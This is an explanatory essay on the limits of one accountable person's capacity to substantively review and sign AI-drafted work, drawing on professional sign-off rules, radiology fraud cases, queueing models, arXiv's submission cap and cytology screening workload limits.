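# How much AI-generated work one accountable person can review and sign

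## What a professional's signature promises

Many kinds of professional work take effect only when a named person approves them. A radiologist signs the report on a scan, a pharmacist checks a filled prescription before the patient gets it, an engineer seals the drawings for a bridge, and at many software companies a second programmer has to approve a code change before it is merged. Drafting usually took longer than checking, so one approver could keep up with several people's work. AI systems can now produce a draft in minutes or seconds, but the approver reads no faster than before.

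Suppose a senior programmer has to approve and sign every change to her company's billing system. Last year her colleagues wrote the changes themselves, about ten reached her each day, and she spent half an hour on each. This year they draft with AI, and a hundred reach her each day. If she still reviews for five hours a day, she has three minutes for each change.

Office workers outside software describe a milder form of the same thing. In the survey behind *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work downstream, with senders skipping the checking and recipients having to verify the claims or redo the task. The programmer also can no longer infer much from how a change looks. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) points out that even when code is tidy, fluently described and passes its tests, it may be unclear whether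 any human checked its assumptions. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, argues that reviewers tend to give polished AI output less scrutiny when it needs more, and that checking it properly takes the skilled people whose time the AI was supposed to save.

In a sign-off, a named person (the signer) approves a piece of work and becomes answerable for it, bearing the professional, legal or employment consequences. A password or a click on an approval button is enough, although *The Signature in Law*, a legal history, cites research suggesting that an electronic signature conveys a weaker sense of the signer's involvement than a handwritten one. The signer does not claim to have written the work. *ClawXiv* (2026), a proposal for archiving research that people produce with AI, says that when a person has barely edited an AI draft, the honest reading of their signature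 is that they reviewed the text and released it.

Substantive review is examination thorough enough that the signer could have found a serious error and stopped the work. Nominal approval is a sign-off given without substantive review. Neither term depends on whether the work turns out to be correct, since a careful reviewer can miss an error and an unread document can have none. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of laws that put a person inside an automated decision, sets similar conditions on blame. It argues that holding that person responsible may be legitimate if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision.

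### Three promises

A signature can carry at least three different promises, and the people who rely on it may not know which one they are getting:

- Examination: "I examined this item."
- Supervision: "I directed and supervised the work that produced it."
- Answerability: "I will answer for it if it is wrong."

The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of a widely used open-source operating system, uses separate tags for these promises. A developer who adds "Reviewed-by" to a proposed change states that he or she has carried out a technical review of it, according to the text reproduced by Gerrit, a code-review site. "Signed-off-by" certifies that the submitter has the right to contribute the code. Maintainers who pass a change along also add this tag, but Engelhardt (2007) noted in *Re: RFC: reviewer's statement of oversight*, a message to the developers' mailing list, that a maintainer's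 sign-off did not imply an in-depth look. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* now requires more of people who submit AI-generated code. The human submitter must review all of it, sign off personally and take full responsibility, and AI agents must not add the "Signed-off-by" tag.

How many items one person can sign depends heavily on what they promise by signing. Promising that they examined each item limits the number most, because ten times as many items take ten times as long to examine. The programmer in the example can honestly make that promise for ten changes a day, or somewhat more if the changes get simpler.

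One person can cover more work by supervising it than by examining every document. A supervisor sets requirements, answers questions and looks at the work at intervals, and the hours this takes grow more with the number of projects than with the number of documents each project produces. In 1986 the ethics board of NSPE, the American professional society for engineers, considered a chief engineer who had too many projects to review every design in detail and sealed his staff's plans anyway, trusting the people he had hired and guided. The board found this unethical unless he had prepared the plans himself or checked them in detail. That rule would have limited each firm's output to what its chief engineer had time to check, and the profession would not accept it. Many engineers objected that the ruling condemned what firms normally did, and in 1990 the board softened it to let the engineer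 seal plans that others had drawn under his direction if he had reviewed them "in some detail".

However, a supervisor must direct the work, and examining it afterward is not enough. An engineer may seal a design only after having had direct control over it, which is called responsible charge. The society's position on responsible charge excludes someone who only reviews the finished drawings. Even after reading every sheet, that person cannot truthfully say "I directed this". The amount of work one person can supervise is also limited, because a supervisor whose staff produce ten times as much has many more decisions to know about.

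Accepting responsibility for a document takes almost no time, so one person can do it for a thousand documents as quickly as software can stamp them. If one document in a hundred contains a serious error and nobody examines any of them, a signer who approves ten a day will let through an error about every ten working days, and one who approves a hundred a day will let through about one a day. The only limit is that the signer's money, insurance and reputation eventually run out, which can be long after the signing.

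### Seven kinds of sign-off

Common sign-offs differ in what they promise and what backs that promise. Every signer below is answerable for the work, so the third column lists what else the signer promises. The legal entries are for the United States unless otherwise noted.

| Work | Who signs | Promise besides answerability | Law or company rule | What can follow a false signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
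| Code approval | A programmer other than the author | Examination | Usually a company or project rule | Discipline by the employer, or loss of approval rights |
| Radiology report | A licensed radiologist | Examination | Law, including federal billing rules | Repayment and penalties; prison for fraud |
| Court filing | A lawyer in the case, or a party who has no lawyer | Examination, as a reasonable inquiry into facts and law | Law (in federal civil cases, Rule 11) | Court sanctions; professional discipline |
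| Audit opinion | The partner who led the audit, in the UK and EU; in the US the audit firm, which discloses the partner's name | Supervision, with review of the main judgments | Law and regulators' rules | Fines or a bar from practice; investor lawsuits |
| Dispensed prescription | A pharmacist, with exceptions for technicians in some places | Examination | State law | Discipline by the pharmacy board; negligence claims |
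| Supervised clinician's care | A supervising doctor | Supervision, sometimes with review of some patient records | State law, where the state requires supervision | Discipline by the medical board; malpractice claims |
| Sealed engineering plan | A licensed engineer | Supervision, with some examination | State law | Discipline by the licensing board, up to loss of the licence |

Unlike the other professionals in this section, programmers generally have no licence to lose, but the rules for reviewing code can still be strict. Google requires review for almost every change to its code, however small. An engineer who marks a change "looks good to me" asserts that the code does what its author claims and that other people can understand it. Contracts and industry standards fall somewhere between law and company rules. Under requirement 6.2.3.1 of the payment-card security standard, in WithPCI's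 copy, when people review custom software by hand before release, the reviewer must be someone other than the author and management must approve the change.

In the licensed professions, a single rule often covers both responsibility for the work and supervision of it. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code, a seal means that the licensee takes professional responsibility for the document, and licensees may not seal another person's work unless they directed and supervised it. Radiology is stricter about how the signer checks the work. The law firm Reed Smith, advising practices that buy draft readings from abroad, wrote that the official interpreting radiologist must always read the images independently.

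### Why anyone asks for a signature

*The Signature in Law* treats a signature mainly as evidence that the signer approved and adopted the contents. A signature also warns the signer to take care and lets the recipient assume that the signer gave the document full attention. Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a regulator might want a human involved in an automated decision. Some of them, such as slowing the process down or protecting jobs, have little to do with quality. For professional sign-off, the most important reasons are catching errors, deterring carelessness, and giving injured people someone to hold to account.

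Managers usually require sign-off to catch errors. After a run of outages at Amazon in early 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company would make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, Amazon denied having such a requirement and told Fortune that only one of the incidents involved AI and none involved AI-written code. A human check can make a large difference. Crootof and colleagues describe a system that Michigan used to detect unemployment-benefit fraud, which accused people and began to take their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human had reviewed the case. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a terrible error rate for reviewed decisions.

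The best evidence on deterrence comes from auditing, where some countries began requiring the partner who leads an audit to sign the report by name. A partner already led each audit, so the rule mainly made that partner's name public. Carcello and Li (2013) studied the change in the UK, using matched companies in the US and elsewhere in Europe for comparison. In the first year, abnormal accruals fell. These are accounting adjustments larger than a company's business would explain, and they can indicate manipulated profits. Auditors also more often qualified their reports with a stated reservation. Audit fees rose too, perhaps because partners did more work, charged more for the added personal risk, or both.

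A similar rule in the Netherlands seems to have done nothing. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) found no substantial change on several measures, and their statistical tests suggested that they would have detected an economically meaningful effect. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* describes the international findings as mixed. The US audit regulator considered a signature requirement in 2009 but settled in 2015 for disclosure of the partner's name (Blay and Gooden, *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality*). Putting a signer's name on the page probably makes some people more careful some of the time, but it would be unwise to count on a larger effect.

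Accountability is the purpose that AI has changed least. *HAIF* observes that nobody can hold an AI system accountable in any meaningful organisational or legal sense, so a person has to be accountable instead. Software developers seem to expect this to last. Respondents in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected code review to become more automated but still thought that humans would have to review AI-generated code, and some cited legal exposure.

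A signature can serve this last purpose without catching any errors. Between May 2007 and January 2008, the Atlanta radiologist Rajashakher Reddy signed more than 70,000 reports for hospitals. Computer records showed that he had viewed images fewer than 5,900 times, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Guilty of Fraudulently Passing Off Diagnoses Prepared by Non-Physician Employees* (2011). Technicians who were not qualified to interpret the scans had read most of them. Some reports went out under his password while he was on aeroplanes with no internet connection. A jury convicted him of fraud and obstruction of justice, and he was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, as AuntMinnie's *Teleradiology firm exec headed to jail* reported. The hospitals and patients had someone to blame, but for most scans they had not received the doctor's reading they were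 paying for.

A later case more closely resembles signing AI drafts. The Radiology Group, also of Atlanta, had contractors in India draft reports, which its American radiologists were supposed to check against the images. One radiologist signed more than 100,000 reports and frequently approved drafts on CT scans in under 30 seconds, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces $3.1 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Radiology Company* (2024). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that a CT scan may contain from fifty to more than 1,000 images, so those approvals allowed at most about 0.6 seconds per image. The company and its chief executive paid to settle the case, but the newspaper reported that the settlement left open whether patients had received wrong diagnoses.

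Reddy chose not to look and profited by it, but the programmer with a hundred changes a day has made no such choice. If her employer insists that she sign all hundred, she comes close to being what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang (cited by Crootof and colleagues) call a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame without any real ability to affect the outcome. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, regard this as the most serious way for oversight to fail, because everyone else believes that a human is in control.

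As organisations use more AI, more reviewers will sign work they can't properly examine unless somebody plans to prevent it. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* contrasts the very low cost of one more AI output with the individual attention a person may need to give each disputed diagnosis or defective filing. An organisation can therefore keep the same reviewer formally in place long after that reviewer has lost the capacity to examine the work. To tell whether this has happened, the organisation needs to know how many items one person can substantively review and sign in a day. It also has to decide whether any items beyond that number will wait, whether someone or something else will do part of the checking, or whether the signer will approve them unread.

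## Working out how much one reviewer can clear

A reviewer can keep up only if reviewing the incoming items properly takes no more time than the reviewer has. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper about overloaded institutions such as patent offices, writes this condition as V × L ≤ C. V is the number of items that need review in a given period, and L is the review time per item at the required depth. C is the review capacity, the reviewer time available at that depth in the same period.

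Take a reviewer who has five hours a day for review and needs 20 minutes for each item. Five hours is 300 minutes, so she can clear 15 items a day. If 12 arrive, they take 240 minutes and she has an hour to spare. If 40 arrive, they need 800 minutes, or more than 13 hours, and she can properly review only 15 of them (37.5%). Then at least one of these things has to happen:

- The queue grows by 25 items a day. After 20 working days, 500 items are waiting, which is nearly seven weeks of work even if nothing new comes in.
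- She spends less time on each item. Sharing 300 minutes among 40 items gives each of them seven and a half minutes.
- She approves 25 items a day unread.

A growing queue is easy to notice. In the other two cases a manager who counts approvals sees 40 a day and no backlog.

The number of errors that escape review can grow much faster than the volume of work. Suppose that one item in 20 contains a serious error and that a full review catches 80% of those errors. If 12 items arrive a day and the reviewer reads them all, an error escapes about once every eight working days. If 40 arrive and she reads 15, about 1.4 errors escape every day, nearly twelve times as many from a little over three times as many items. She also catches slightly more errors (0.6 a day instead of 0.48), so the problem doesn't show up in her record of catches.

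How much she loses by reading all 40 quickly depends on how early in a review errors turn up. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume that each minute of review catches the same fraction of the remaining errors, so the early minutes catch the most. A review of seven and a half minutes would then catch about 45% of the errors, and about 1.1 a day would escape, fewer than if she read 15 items and skipped 25. But if a reviewer needs five minutes just to understand what an item is for, a quick review may catch almost nothing.

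Some evidence from patent examination suggests that reviews get worse when reviewers have less time. Naito cites a 2017 study in which Frakes and Wasserman looked at examiners who were given fewer hours per application when they were promoted. After promotion, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

### Queues form before the day is full

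Even with 12 arrivals a day, items will sometimes have to wait, because they don't arrive at neat intervals. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard formula from queueing theory for the average wait before work on an item begins:

average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average time per item

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, and c² measures how much the time per item varies. c² is the variance divided by the square of the average, so it is zero if every item takes equally long. The formula assumes that items arrive at random and that one reviewer, or one team acting as a unit, handles them one at a time.

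With 12 items a day, ρ is 0.8 and the first term equals 4. If every item takes exactly 20 minutes, the average wait is 40 minutes of reviewing time. With 14 items a day, ρ is about 0.93, the first term equals 14, and the wait is 140 minutes, nearly half of her review day. At 15 a day there is no stable average, because she can never make up the time she loses when the queue is empty. Fifteen is therefore a ceiling, and an employer who wants prompt reviews should plan for fewer.

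Approved items can also come back. If one in ten returns with a fault that takes her an hour to fix, the average item takes 26 minutes of her time instead of 20, and she can clear only eleven a day. She can then no longer keep up with the 12 that arrive each day, which previously left her an hour to spare.

### How AI drafts can lengthen the wait

Bartolucci and Vivo apply the same accounting to a team that can either do a task by hand or review an AI draft of it. The AI route costs the team the review time plus, when an error escapes and comes back, the time to repair it:

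average time per AI-drafted task = review time + chance that an error escapes × average repair time

AI saves the team's attention only if this total is less than the average time to do the task by hand. How fast the AI writes the draft does not affect this comparison.

In the paper's example, a task done by hand takes an hour on average, and the time varies little (c² is 0.10). A reviewer spends half an hour on each AI draft, and 15% of drafts later come back for repair. An AI-drafted task averages 51 minutes, which implies that a repair takes about two hours and 20 minutes. Most AI-drafted tasks take half an hour and a few take nearly three hours, so the time per task varies far more than it does by hand (c² is 1.25).

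That variation lengthens the queue. A task that takes five times as long as another is five times as likely to be under way when a new task arrives, and the new task then waits five times as long, on average, for it to finish. The delay a task causes therefore rises with the square of its length, so a few long repairs can outweigh the half-hours saved on everything else.

If the team has one hour of attention available per hour, the formula gives these averages:

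| Tasks arriving per hour | Wait, by hand | Wait, AI drafts | Wait plus work, by hand | Wait plus work, AI drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 min | 42 min | 1 h 33 min | 1 h 33 min |
| 0.76 | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 45 min | 2 h 45 min | 2 h 36 min |
| 0.9 | 4 h 57 min | 3 h 7 min | 5 h 57 min | 3 h 58 min |
| 1.1 | Grows without limit | 13 h 45 min | Grows without limit | 14 h 36 min |

When fewer than about 0.76 tasks arrive an hour, tasks wait longer with AI drafts than when the team works by hand. Each task takes less of the team's time on average, but the time varies more from task to task. Above that rate, AI drafts shorten the wait, because the team working by hand is so close to its limit that the time saved matters more than the variation.

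Bartolucci and Vivo emphasise the case where AI makes things worse, but their numbers support it only weakly. They compare only the wait before work starts. When the work itself is included, an AI-drafted task takes at most a little over a minute longer from arrival to completion, and at many arrival rates it takes less time. Rarer and longer repairs would make the effect bigger, and some organisations may well have them, but the paper contains no measurements from real workplaces.

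The team's maximum output matters more for planning. By hand, the team can complete at most one task an hour. With AI drafts, it can complete 1 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.18, an increase of only 18% even though drafting now takes almost no time. If 1.1 tasks arrive per hour, the team has to use AI drafts for at least 61% of them to keep up, and if 1.2 arrive, it can't keep up even by using AI drafts for all of them.

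To work out its own ceiling, an organisation has to time repairs as well as reviews. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI will look cheaper than it is if customers, auditors or another team are left to deal with the errors that reviewers miss. Long repairs are also rare, so estimating their effect takes a long series of records. The model treats the team's attention as a single pool, but the shortage is often of a few senior people who handle the difficult cases and approvals.

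### Why a busy reviewer checks less

So far the reviewer has spent a fixed time on each draft. In practice she can glance at a draft, guess how likely it is to contain a serious error, and decide how long to spend on it. Bartolucci and Vivo work out what she should do to minimize the combined harm from errors and delays.

The value of one more minute of review is the chance that an error is still there, times the share of remaining errors that a minute catches, times the loss if the error escapes. The cost of that minute is the harm done by keeping everything else in the queue waiting. She should go on reviewing for as long as the next minute is worth more than it costs. For some drafts even the first minute is not worth it, and she should let those through unchecked. The level of risk at which checking starts to pay is:

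threshold = cost of delay per minute / (share of remaining errors caught per minute × loss from an escaped error)

As the queue gets busier, each minute of review causes more delay, so the threshold for checking a draft rises. More drafts then go through unchecked, and the reviewer spends less time on those she does check.

In one example, drafts keep arriving at the same rate but risky ones become more common. Risky drafts need more review, so the team gets busier and the average wait rises from 0.75 to 1.76 hours. The chance of error above which a draft gets any review rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. A draft with a 25% chance of containing an error gets about 26 minutes of review in the calmer case and none in the busier one. For a draft with a 50% chance, review falls from 46 minutes to 13. So even a reviewer who is neither lazy nor too trusting of the machine spends less time on the same draft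 when risky drafts are more common.

Whether this policy is sensible depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a delay. In the example, a missed error is no worse than a four-hour delay to one task. That may be fair for a routine customer query, but not for a prescription or the drawings for a bridge, where the much greater harm would justify checking more drafts and accepting a longer queue. A professional whose signature promises that she examined every item would break that promise by letting any through unchecked.

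People may also change what they submit when reviewers check less of it. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models scientific reviewing and assumes that once load exceeds capacity, the share of claims that reviewers verify falls to capacity divided by load. That would be 37.5% for the reviewer with 40 arrivals. In the model, as that share falls, an author gains more by making a paper look good and less by making it right. Once it falls far enough, an author who cares only about the score puts no effort into being right. Real authors have other motives, and the model has not been fitted to data, but it is plausible that overloaded reviewers receive worse work as well as checking less of it.

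### What extra reviewers buy

Hiring is the obvious response to overload. Naito shows that it only postpones the problem if the load compounds, growing by the same percentage each year, while capacity grows by the same amount each year. Any quantity that compounds eventually overtakes one that grows in a straight line. If capacity does not grow at all after an initial increase, the time until overload is:

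years until overload = ln(capacity today / load today) / ln(1 + annual growth rate of load)

If arrivals grew by 30% a year, the reviewer with 12 arrivals and room for 15 would be overloaded in about ten months. Two reviewers would be overloaded in about three and a half years, and four in just over six. Each doubling of capacity would delay overload by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load would delay it by only 11.4 years.

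However, postponement can be valuable. If the employer added one reviewer every year, the team would keep up for about ten years and would then have eleven reviewers. The case for hiring is much weaker when growth is very fast. For the programmer whose daily changes went from ten to a hundred in a year, doubling capacity would gain less than four months if that growth continued.

Slowing the load's growth delays overload more than a single increase in capacity does. If growth falls from 30% to 15% a year and capacity stays the same, the time left until overload nearly doubles, however long it was. If capacity compounds at least as fast as the load, overload never comes. Naito thinks this is unrealistic for trained human reviewers and assumes that better tools raise their output only by a limited factor. The conclusion depends on that assumption, and would not follow if checking tools improved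 as quickly as drafting tools and a signer could properly rely on them.

Naito calls the condition V × L ≤ C an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, and nobody has measured how fast the review time per item is growing. The argument covers only work where errors can do severe harm, a person or organisation is accountable for them, and anyone may submit. It does not apply where a machine can verify that the output is correct, or where the institution controls its own caseload, as a hospital does when its own doctors use AI for diagnosis. By the same reasoning, it does not apply to the programmer's employer, which decides how many changes to ask for.

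### Limiting what comes in

An institution that can't add capacity fast enough can restrict the work it accepts. Selecting work by quality is difficult, because human screeners would use up the time the restriction is supposed to save, and AI screeners can make mistakes or be fooled. Naito therefore proposes charging for features that a computer can count, such as the claims, pages and cited references in a patent application.

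The proposal compares each count with the median for past submissions in the same field. Counts at or below the median don't affect the score. For counts above it, the proposal multiplies together their ratios to the median, so (with equal weights) an application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Ordinary submissions go straight into the queue. Those with high scores, or from people who have used up their allowance, have to pay a cost first. The institution also fixes its reviewers' total hours per period, say 100 a week, and carries unfinished work over to the next.

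Naito worries that a fee high enough to restrain a rich company would shut out everyone else, and describes an alternative in which a person with verified identity has to wait in an office for each extra submission. With a base time of two hours, a submission eight times over the threshold would require 16 hours of waiting. Naito does not recommend this system as it stands and uses it only to show that the requirements can be met together. The burden would fall hardest on people who are disabled, poor or far from an office, while a large company could hire people to wait.

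The European Patent Office already charges a fee for every claim after the fifteenth and every page after the thirty-fifth. Naito cites research finding that after the office introduced its charge for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. AI should make it much easier to rewrite claims this way, which is why the proposal scores several features at once.

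In Naito's simulations, a limit on submissions combined with the score delays overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. The inputs are assumptions, and the advantage disappears in most runs if applicants learn to beat the score within about six years. Naito concedes that they might need only one or two. The paper's more robust recommendations are a limit per submitter and a cap on review hours. The cap protects reviewers from overload, but the backlog still grows if too much work keeps arriving.

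### The cap at arXiv

Since 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has limited each person to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Its volunteer moderators could already restrict unusually prolific submitters at their discretion. Writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explained that before AI there was a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce papers, and called the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and procedures.

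Monthly submissions show why it acted:

| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026, the last month before the cap | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month under it | 42,152 |

Submissions grew by roughly 10% a year over the first eight years and by roughly 40% a year over the next two. At 40% a year, doubling the number of moderators would cover about two years of growth. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

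Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that the October figure was a record, about 4% above September's. One month is not enough to judge the cap, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. Still, the total may well keep rising, because the cap does not affect people who submit one or two papers a month, and new submitters can keep joining. The cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. Naito's calculations assume that a limit per submitter eventually stops the growth in volume, which would require the number of submitters to stop growing too. People might also put more material into each paper, which would make each one take longer to review.

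The cap might still help the moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. This could delay other people's papers by days or weeks. If he is right, limiting the heaviest submitters could shorten those delays even while total submissions rise. The length of the delays would therefore be a better test of the cap than the number of submissions.

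Other restrictions apply only to certain types of paper or author. In 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. The Decoder noted that arXiv had never officially accepted these, but moderators had let them in at their discretion. In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop, as Gault recounts. According to its director, Cohen (2026), the social science archive SocArXiv turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, to relieve its moderators and gain time to write a policy.

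### Weighing access against review

Restrictions on intake keep out good work as well as bad. Avasthi (2026) objects that under arXiv's cap, how fast science enters the record depends on volunteers' time instead of on how much science people are doing. A researcher with AI tools and automated experiments may now get from a question to a result in days, and could have a third sound paper ready in the same month. Rejected submissions also count toward the limit, so a mistaken rejection uses up one of the author's two submissions for the month.

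Naito replies to such objections that an overloaded institution rations access even when no one intends it to. People wait longer, or they get a decision from someone who barely read their submission. A published limit at least lets them see the rule and challenge it. A right to submit also need not include a right to an immediate decision. A patent office, for example, could record the filing date at once so that applicants who wait do not lose priority.

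This argument is persuasive for arXiv. A prolific author can usually hold a third paper until next month or post it elsewhere, while the large number of weak papers delays everyone. But arXiv moderators check papers less thoroughly than a signer does and don't answer for whether a paper is correct, so the case is only a rough guide to professional sign-off. The argument is much weaker for courts, where Naito accepts that a cap on filings would be far harder to justify because access to a court is a right. If a deadline is about to pass, a court can't tell someone with a third genuine claim to try another court or come back next month.

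A company can limit intake more easily when the work comes from its own staff. The programmer's employer could tell her colleagues to stop sending changes once her review hours are full. The company would get new features later, but nobody outside it would lose a right, and she would not have to sign changes she had no time to read.

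## Reading medical images and slides, and the limits set on it

Cytotechnologists look for abnormal cells under a microscope, mostly on slides from Pap tests, which screen for cervical cancer. American law already limits anyone who does the first examination of these slides, called primary screening, to 100 slides in 24 hours.

The limit on screening slides followed a scandal over Pap tests. In November 1987 a Wall Street Journal headline described "cut-rate Pap mills" whose screeners had an incentive to rush, according to Paxton's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (2010). Some laboratories paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. At 200 slides in eight hours, a screener has an average of 2.4 minutes for each. Birdsong (2012) told a federal advisory committee that the article described several women who were harmed after their Pap tests wrongly came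 back as normal. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). The regulations under CLIA allow at most 100 slides in eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes each.

### How the cap works

The current regulation, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules), counts every slide a person examines in 24 hours, across all laboratories. It also requires that the 100 slides take at least eight hours, so someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50. Robert Bredt, a laboratory director and inspector whom Paxton interviewed, pointed out that a laboratory with one slide a year could break the rule if someone there read it in four minutes.

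Under the regulation, 100 is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a performance target. The technical supervisor, typically a pathologist, must set a limit for each screener based on that person's accuracy and reassess it at least every six months. Bredt estimated that in practice 95% to 99% of screeners had the maximum as their personal limit.

Nobody derived the number from evidence about errors. Birdsong said no robust data supported it, but that some limit was clearly needed. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later timed 102 cytotechnologists, and *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016) reported that their median times for a full examination implied a limit close to 100 a day. This is weak support, because screeners had worked under the cap for two decades and may have paced themselves to fit it. Gutierrez, an official at the Food and Drug Administration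 (FDA), also noted that using the slower, 75th-percentile times could require a different limit.

Some states set lower limits. California's was 80 when Paxton wrote. New York allows 80 gynecologic slides, or up to 96 for an experienced and accurate screener with the laboratory director's written approval. New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) contains a proposal from August to raise the general limit to 100 and drop the special approvals.

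The cap is at least easy to audit, because laboratories must record both slides and hours. If a screener goes over the limit, the laboratory must have all of that day's slides screened again, according to Bredt. But he had never seen a laboratory catch a violation itself. Managers checked that nobody had screened more than 100 slides but did not divide by the hours worked, and were surprised when he did.

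### Rescreening a tenth of the negatives

A technical supervisor must confirm every Pap slide that the screener considers abnormal, and must sign the report. A supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist must also re-examine at least 10% of the slides that the screener considers normal before the laboratory reports those results. The laboratory selects these cases at random from its whole caseload and must include some patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer.

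Suppose a screener examines 100 Pap slides and calls 90 of them normal. The supervisor looks at the ten abnormal ones, and a second person looks at nine of the 90 normal ones. The remaining 81 patients get a result based on one person's examination. If the screener missed an abnormality, there is only about a one in ten chance that anyone looks at that slide again, or somewhat more if the patient is at high risk.

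The rescreen therefore catches few individual errors, but it shows the supervisor how accurate each screener is, and the supervisor must use the results to set that screener's limit. It also leaves cytotechnologists able to screen fewer new slides, because each slide they re-examine counts toward their own limit of 100.

Another rule helps laboratories find past errors. When a patient turns out to have cancer or a high-grade lesion (a severe precancerous change), the laboratory must recheck all her available slides from the previous five years that were read as normal. If it finds a discrepancy that affects her current care, it must notify her doctor and correct the report.

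### When a machine chooses what to look at

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans a slide and picks out 22 small areas, called fields of view, for the screener to examine. A competing system, FocalPoint, followed in 2008 with ten fields per slide, according to Gagnon (2012). If the screener sees nothing abnormal in the selected fields and the specimen is adequate, the slide is negative. Otherwise, the screener must examine the whole slide.

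The instructions for the two machines allowed up to 200 slides a day on one and 170 on the other. They did not explain how to count a slide when a screener examined the selected fields and then the whole slide by hand, and federal inspectors counted differently from those of the College of American Pathologists, the profession's accrediting body. The FDA settled the matter in July 2010 with *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*. A slide counts as half if the screener examines only the selected fields, one if the screener examines all of it by hand, and one and a half if the screener does both. The total may not exceed 100 in a workday of at least eight hours.

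One of the FDA's examples is a mixed day. The last column applies the rate of 4.8 minutes for each full count:

| Type of examination | Slides | Count toward the limit | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional smears, examined in full | 15 | 15 | 72 |
| Liquid-based slides, examined in full | 20 | 20 | 96 |
| Selected fields only | 60 | 30 | 144 |
| Selected fields, then the full slide | 20 | 30 | 144 |
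| Total | 115 | 95 | 456 |

The screener has examined 115 slides and can add five more to the count before reaching the limit. That is enough for ten more slides if none needs a full examination, but only three if they all do.

How much the machine raises the limit depends on how often the screener has to go back to the whole slide. If every slide goes through the machine first:

maximum slides per day = 100 / (0.5 + share that also need a full examination)

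A screener who never needs a full examination may screen up to 200 slides. If a quarter of the slides need one, the maximum is 133. If half do, it is 100, the same as without the machine. The slides that need both examinations have the same effect as repairs in Bartolucci and Vivo's model.

Bredt reported an objection that the count of one and a half is too high, because a screener who goes back to the whole slide already has an impression of it and should need less time for the second look. The rule also gives a screener under pressure a reason not to order a full examination, since each one uses as much of the day's limit as two more slides reviewed by the quick method.

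### What happened to detection

The machines could help a screener find more disease or get through more slides, but the early studies gave little reason to expect large gains in both. Elsheikh (2012) reviewed these studies for a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology. Output barely changed in some studies and more than doubled in others, to over 200 slides a day. The studies that found significantly better detection reported only modest gains in output. Accuracy did not improve significantly at 140 to 160 slides a day, and screeners could miss more high-grade lesions above 100 a day.

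Ann Moriarty, who chaired the College of American Pathologists' cytopathology committee, concluded in Paxton's article that a laboratory should decide what share of abnormal slides it wants to catch and then set the workload that achieves it. If catching 95% meant 40 slides a day, the limit should be 40. Gutierrez later proposed weighting the count by each screener's own recorded times, within a permitted range. That would make the count more realistic, but a fast screener could still be careless.

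The FDA's half-slide count also applies to a newer system, which scans the whole slide and uses an AI program to pick out cells and display them in a gallery with 30 main images. Hologic's labelling, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), allows up to 200 such reviews a day if the screener never has to go back to the glass slide.

In Hologic's study, pairs of cytotechnologists and pathologists at four laboratories examined 1,994 slides, first by hand and later with the AI. They caught 81.5% of high-grade lesions and cancers with the AI and 74.0% by hand, according to a copy of the FDA's decision summary in Innolitics' *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI algorithm* (2024). With the AI, they also wrongly classified 5.2% of the other slides as high-grade lesions or cancers, up from 2.8% by hand, and in practice each false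 alarm takes up a pathologist's time.

The results behind this average varied widely between laboratories. Detection rose from 54.4% to 83.8% at one and fell from 87.4% to 77.5% at another. Without the laboratory that improved most, combined detection was 80.7% with the AI and 80.1% by hand, so nearly all of the gain came from a laboratory where manual screening had gone badly. A laboratory that already does well should test the system on its own slides before doubling anyone's workload.

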